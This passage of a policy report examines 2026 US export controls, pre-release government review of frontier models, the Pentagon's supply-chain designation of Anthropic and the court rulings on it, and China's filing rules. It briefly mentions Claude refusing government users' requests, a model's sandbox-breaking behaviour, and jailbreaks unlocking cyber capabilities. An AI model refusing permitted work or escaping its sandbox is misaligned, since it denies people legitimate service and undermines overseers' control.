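The June order had several features of a formal gate. A named official signed it, cited a statute and explained how to apply for a licence. A company can know much more in advance when Commerce uses the same body of law to make a general rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Letters to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
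| Who decides | BIS, under a rule for all developers | The Commerce Secretary, for one developer |
| Criteria | Training calculations, whether weights are public, recipient's location and headquarters | Risk of diversion, with no published threshold |
| Notice | About four months before licensing was due to begin | Calls on the day, then immediate effect |
| Way to get permission | Published exceptions, or a licence under stated presumptions | A licence with no stated test, or negotiation |

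Anthropic got its models back through negotiation. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, and Lutnick addressed the second and third letters to him. Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. In September, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quoted the secretary on why the administration now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." A smaller developer might make the same fixes but have no founder who can get a meeting with a cabinet secretary.

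Officials can defend this discretion because it lets them act quickly. Four months' notice would be useless if attackers had found a way to use Mythos 5's full abilities. A published threshold can also miss the danger. The Diffusion Rule's threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, which does not change when someone discovers a jailbreak, and the rule did not restrict hosted access. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

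An emergency can justify acting first, but Commerce had more than two weeks before 30 June to write down its findings and what would make it act again. It could have published a standard without revealing the technical details of the jailbreak. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its public list, for models of concern once it had settled on technical limits. Every developer could then check its own models against those limits. The Atlantic Council observed that the private agreement with Anthropic left the next company with no clear guidance.

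Officials and Anthropic also treated the department's power as extending beyond exports. Lutnick announced on 30 June that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Yet Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed four weeks earlier, sets up voluntary reviews before release and disclaims any licensing requirement for AI models. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other partners, at home and abroad, should get Mythos 5.

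At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

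## US government review before release and the list of trusted partners

The process Kessler described is formally voluntary. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release and to work with officials to choose the first outside users. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law against two Anthropic models, and developers have since had to consider that precedent when deciding whether to take part.

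### The order clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design a classified test for AI models and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. The three departments had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

The test under Section 3(a) measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

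A developer could work out whether a model exceeded the Diffusion Rule's computing threshold, but under the order it has to ask whether a model is covered. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, warned that developers have little ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The test is also narrow. As worded, the order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

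Section 3(b) allows a developer to ask, under the framework, whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. A draft in May had a 90-day window, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The 30 days end when partners receive the model, and the public usually waits longer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. For example, a full 30-day review followed by two weeks with partners would delay public release by 44 days.

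The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define "trusted partner", give criteria for choosing one, or specify who decides if the developer and officials disagree.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This limits what agencies can do under section 3, but it doesn't stop them from using their existing powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government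 for breaching section 3(c).

Officials soon disagreed about who should do the testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been evaluating models and publishing the results. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally, and OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve the centre's role. Without the published results, outsiders lost one of the few ways to compare a developer's safety claims with the government's findings.

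### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, but instead announced a limited preview. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The restriction covered all three models in the series: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

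McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That would be a larger role than being told who OpenAI's partners were, because officials could refuse a customer instead of leaving the choice to OpenAI.

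OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The company said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

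OpenAI's own tests gave officials some reason to look closely. On one benchmark for exploiting software flaws, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview while writing a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the components of an attack but did not produce a working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of its "Critical" rating. The government has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found a danger that OpenAI missed.

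About 20 partners had access during the preview, according to Quartz. Meanwhile, CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the approval process, which he called a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI began the public launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started.

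The process differed from the one in the order in several ways.

| | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Classified process, with determinations by the NSA director | Evaluation by CAISI |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | While about 20 partners were using it |
| Choice of partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI shared the names; Altman said officials approved each customer |
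| Public release | No role for the government | Launch one day after a reported green light |

Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in how quickly it cleared models from OpenAI and its competitors. Neither the order nor OpenAI's announcement addresses this conflict of interest.

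### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. The Next Web reported that an official, when asked about this, said "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), White House staff went through the finished text with invited companies on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it.

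Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. The risks could include biological weapons, which the order's cyber test does not measure. Quartz reported that Sol's biology skills were already among the reasons for federal scrutiny in June.

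The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release, perhaps partly because the government cannot limit who uses a model that anyone can download. But the exclusion lets a developer avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which would give every attacker permanent access to the model. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a review, so the exclusion matters most for developers that publish their weights anyway, including the Chinese companies whose models worry officials.

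During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, requires storage in a high-security environment and calls for detailed logs of who uses it. Axios does not specify whether the limits apply to the developer's employees, the government's or both. If they cover the developer's engineers, a review could interrupt their work on the model. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Reviewing a model at that stage means testing something close to the product customers will use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

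Companies that the White House did not invite had no way to learn the rules. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry feared these firms would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework anyway. But a small developer whose next model is much better than its last may not know that it should ask about the framework.

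The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. There is good reason to withhold test questions, which a developer could train its model to answer, and details of the attacks a model can carry out, but less reason to withhold definitions and procedures. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, makes this point and argues that officials could protect dangerous details with targeted restrictions. It adds that a favourable review does little to reassure the public if nobody can check the evaluators' methods.

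### The lawsuit over the framework's text

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records, to request the framework's text, the participants' names and the legal authority for the reviews. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would soon lose their value because officials could apply the framework again with each new model, every few weeks or months.

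The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all the useful content redacted. The pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September, and the two sides reached an agreement. The government nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its reply of 30 October listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

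| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, privileged discussions |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged discussions |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming cleared partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

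The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. To use it to withhold the framework, the government must now claim that at least part of the text is classified. In August, however, an official defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified documents need not be public. Officials may have classified the text later, or the August remark may have been careless. A court could require a fuller explanation, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by early November.

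The only record the government gave in response to the question of legal authority was the draft order, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The draft is nine days older than the signed order and more than two months older than the framework. A voluntary programme needs less legal authority than a licensing system because nobody has to obey it. But without a later document, it is unclear what law, if any, officials rely on when they decide who may receive a private company's product.

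### Who chooses the trusted partners

The claim that the government now approves Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists comes from CNBC's July report, reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people told CNBC that officials were dictating who got access, but only one said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

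A single anonymous source also told CNBC that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The executive order instead assigns the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute repairs. These jobs can overlap, because officials who know which companies maintain vital software also know which ones could make good use of a powerful model. The White House has not named Gold Eagle's members or published its terms.

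The government's list of withheld records is better evidence about partner approval. It describes 28 messages, including one letter from Commerce, in which the government told AI laboratories which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview. The messages span 12 weeks and average one every three days, but the last date may only reflect when officials stopped searching for records.

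This supports Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval. It also makes the White House's denial hard to accept in full, because a company that needs officials to clear its early users does not fully control the scope of its release. The list does not show whether officials ever rejected a name, so they may have approved everyone the laboratories proposed.

The government said it withheld the names because it had taken them from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Developers therefore appear to supply the candidates, and a company that is not already a customer of the right developer may never be considered, even if its work is important. The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A list based on large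 customers could easily miss these small organisations.

No complete list of trusted partners is public. OpenAI did not name its 20 or so partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in September as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", though outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. Protect Democracy says in its complaint that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to join, and that clients cannot tell whether their supplier has privileged access.

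The firm in Tirana has no application form. An American developer might include it on a customer list, but the firm might not learn that it had been listed or refused. It is also unclear how far foreign organisations qualify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (August 2026) could not establish whether any foreign governments would be eligible, and the European Union declined to comment.

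### Reviews of later models

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before releasing it in September. It was the first model the company had rated as having a critical level of cyber capability. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman acknowledged that the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", and described the process as productive.

On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to some cybersecurity customers, with other paying customers to follow, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Users on the free and cheapest plans did not get it. Like GPT-5.6, Astra was released in stages, but OpenAI presented the safeguards as its own response to a security breach involving two of its other models. There is no public account of how long the government had Astra, what it found or whether it asked for the staged release.

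In November, Anthropic invited organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for life sciences as well as the one for cybersecurity (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, without joining the cybersecurity programme.

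In July, only a narrow set of American organisations could use Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic was offering the model's successor to companies in the United States and abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of research product management, said the company had tested the new models for longer. The government still helps review applications for the highest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

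Less is known about Google's Gemini 4. In May, the Commerce Department announced an agreement to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). White House officials later told CAISI to take the announcement down. Google also commented on the draft framework, but that does not show it submitted Gemini 4 for review. Neither companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

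### How a request gains force

A developer can refuse a voluntary review without breaking any rule, but it may agree because the government has other powers that could harm it much more than the review would. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by private letter, with immediate effect, and the government is also a large customer. Officials do not have to mention these powers when they request a review, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June.

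A developer may agree to a voluntary review even if it thinks the government would probably do nothing if it refused. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer expects the review to delay its launch by 14 days, and believes that refusing would carry a one-in-four chance of an order keeping the model off the market for 80 days. The expected delay from refusing is 20 days, so the developer agrees to the review. With these figures, it would agree whenever it put the chance of an order above 17.5%.

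The request is more effective because Commerce has not published the conditions under which it would restrict a model. If it had, a developer whose model clearly did not meet them could refuse with little risk. As it is, no developer can be sure that refusing is safe. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes companies trying to judge officials' personalities and wider politics as much as policy.

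A voluntary arrangement is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion LegalTech could sue over the June restrictions because Commerce had issued a letter. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no comparable government decision to contest, because OpenAI had formally chosen whom to serve. OpenAI had little reason to sue over a request it had accepted.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which fits this explanation, and Kessler's July testimony also supports it. But companies had been cooperating before June. In May, Axios reported that leading laboratories saw a need to work with the government to "avoid more draconian steps". The export-control order probably strengthened an existing fear of such steps.

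Developers can also have good reasons to take part. Government specialists may find a dangerous flaw that the company missed, and a successful review can reassure customers. Altman gave a similar reason after GPT-5.6's launch, saying that companies that want broad access to powerful models need confidence in their safety claims, or the public will quickly become uncomfortable. OpenAI's cooperation therefore doesn't prove that the government coerced it. The restriction on customers is better evidence of pressure, because OpenAI publicly said it disliked the restriction but accepted it anyway.

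### Licensing or cooperation

Writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the government now performs the functions of a licensing authority by setting standards that models must meet, deciding who can use them early and approving their public release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, makes the same case and adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some critics on the right also see the process as licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

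Conner's main worry is that an administration could abuse its power. It could secretly give early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election, or delay one company's model to help a competitor. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical and offers no evidence that either has happened. The think tank accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model, and that even the June action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when that power is used.

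The government points to the order itself, which disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for staying out. Under a real licensing law, releasing a covered model without permission would be illegal. According to PBS, the administration said when Trump signed the order that it was not overseeing all new models because that would chill free speech and innovation. The framework also leaves out open models and probably many less advanced ones. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach as "a step in the right direction", but called giving the NSA director so much discretion a dangerous precedent.

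The government's position is more convincing for public releases than for early access. The main evidence that it controls public launches is its reported approval of GPT-5.6, and no similar approval is known for Astra. For early access, the government's own records describe partners as "cleared", and the developer has no published grounds for insisting on a partner that officials reject.

A licensing law would also give developers protections they now lack, such as a published standard, a written decision and a right of appeal. Developers can decline to take part in the current arrangement, but how free they are to do so depends on what would happen to a company that refused. Neither side has to disclose participation, so a developer could already have refused without the public finding out.

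## Developers' limits on government use and the government's response

As a customer, a government that wants to use a frontier model has to accept the developer's terms or negotiate new ones. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had a dispute over two limits on how the military could use Claude. The department responded by restricting who else could use Anthropic's products.

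### The two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person making the decision.

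Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could combine them into a profile of every person. More reliable models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but the objection to surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law.

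Both limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. It could influence a model's behaviour only beforehand, through training.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it was dissatisfied.

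### A standard clause, and OpenAI's deal

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services the department buys. Under such a provision, only the law limits how the department may use the services, and those limits can change with the law without the developer's consent. A supplier that wants its own limit would need an exception to the policy.

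OpenAI announced a deal with the department on 27 February, the day the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. Amodei had just lost the department as a customer to a rival, so his description is weak evidence about the contract.

If OpenAI's deal followed Hegseth's January policy, OpenAI accepted any lawful use and relied on technical safeguards to block particular requests. Anthropic had instead asked the department to promise not to make certain requests. A technical safeguard can work even if a user ignores the contract, but it protects against lawful mass surveillance only if the developer is allowed to block lawful requests. Some OpenAI and Google employees later supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, according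 to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### From ultimatum to designation

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

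Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate the company, and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

The designation dates from 3 March, but sources give different dates because Hegseth announced it before completing the legal steps. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Hegseth posted the announcement on 27 February, the formal determination is dated 3 March, and the company received notice on 4 March. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) also gives 3 March for the determination.

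Hegseth made two designations, under separate laws. Both relied on a four-page risk assessment, dated 2 March, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### What contractors have to do

The department told the court that its contractors may not use Anthropic's products while working on department contracts. The department gave contractors and its own offices 180 days to comply. If the firm in Tirana also tested software as a subcontractor on a US military project, it could still use Claude for Albanian hospitals but not for the military work.

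The two kinds of work can be hard to separate because many companies use Claude inside another company's product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses, and to check carefully what they would be promising in any certificate. A contractor may find it easier to drop Claude altogether, which would extend the designation's effect to work outside the department's power.

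In his post, Hegseth had claimed that power by banning "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this, but Hegseth never withdrew the statement. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

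Civilian agencies followed Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform, and the Treasury stopped using them. Yet in April, news organisations reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, had begun using Mythos.

One of the designations was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. A designation under that section can also prompt a council of several agencies to consider excluding the supplier from the whole government, though that has not happened to Anthropic.

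### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under § 4713 go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. The other designation rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law, and Anthropic challenged it in California together with Trump's order and Hegseth's post. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

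Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. In his assessment, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to treat the company as a greater risk. The department had accepted the same usage limits for about two years, and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covert action, not open insistence on a contract term. The department's technical argument had meanwhile changed. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later discussed only the danger that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the department tests each new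 model and decides when to install it.

The process was also faulty. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation and learned its factual basis only after suing. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

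Michael soon said that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under § 4713.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had refused on 8 April to suspend that designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that keeping judges out of the military's AI purchases during an active conflict mattered more than the possible financial harm to one company. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

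Congress wrote § 4713 more broadly than § 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, but motive did not matter.

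The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused requests from government users and that Anthropic might enforce its contract terms through training. It accepted the department's fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The California record makes the evidence look weaker. The refusals it describes occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. In what appears to be the same incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

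On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The order of events partly supports each court. Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests the term mattered. But Amodei had already criticised military uses of AI in an essay and an interview, and Michael's assessment cited the company's public statements. A dispute over a contract term also cannot explain a ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, although the Washington court was not reviewing that ban.

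| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Free speech | Government retaliated | Department acted over a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation stands |

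Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She wrote that, under the ruling, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

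Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of wide importance. That argument is hard to accept, because the majority's reading could apply to any supplier whose model refuses a task the department considers necessary. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

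### Who should set the limits

The government's argument starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no similar control over Anthropic's managers. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). On this view, if surveillance law is out of date, elected legislators should update it, and a supplier should not write its own version into a contract.

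The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if the department called them in real time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, a commander who had to call a company for permission during an attack would have good reason to choose another supplier.

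Anthropic argues that a seller knows where its product fails and may decline to sell it for those uses. Its brief accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. At the hearing in May, its lawyer said that the department could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also said that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of arguing in public.

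The penalty could also discourage other developers from setting limits or explaining them. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument to the court in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

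These arguments conflict less than the two sides' language suggests. Accountability is a good reason for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms. It is even a good reason to keep Claude out of contractors' work on weapons, because the department may depend on a subcontractor's software that it didn't choose. But accountability doesn't justify punishing Anthropic for criticism or interfering with its unrelated business. Anthropic has a right to refuse a sale, but that doesn't entitle it to stay in the military's supply chain through other companies.

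It remains disputed whether the department needed such a severe measure. Lin pointed to the ordinary rules for banning a contractor, which also bar most subcontracts above $45,000. Those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so they might not fully cover software like Claude. They would also have required the department to notify Anthropic and give it a formal chance to object before imposing a ban.

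## Approval systems set by law in China and the European Union

China and the European Union have rules written specifically for AI, whereas the US government acted against Anthropic under laws on exports and military purchasing that Congress did not write with AI models in mind. In China, a provider must file with the authorities before offering most generative AI services to the public. In the EU, a provider can release a general-purpose model without permission, but the European Commission can investigate the model and restrict its sale.

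### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company or research institute uses only internally. Providers must file through their local cyberspace authority if their services have "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). This wording is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

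Providers of new services go through a national procedure run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that builds a product on a model already on the national register, for example through an API, registers the product with the local authority instead.

National filing includes a security assessment, which the provider carries out itself or pays another company to do. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a document called TC260-003. It listed 31 risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and forbidden political content, and gave pass marks:

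| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so a model that refuses all political questions cannot pass. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

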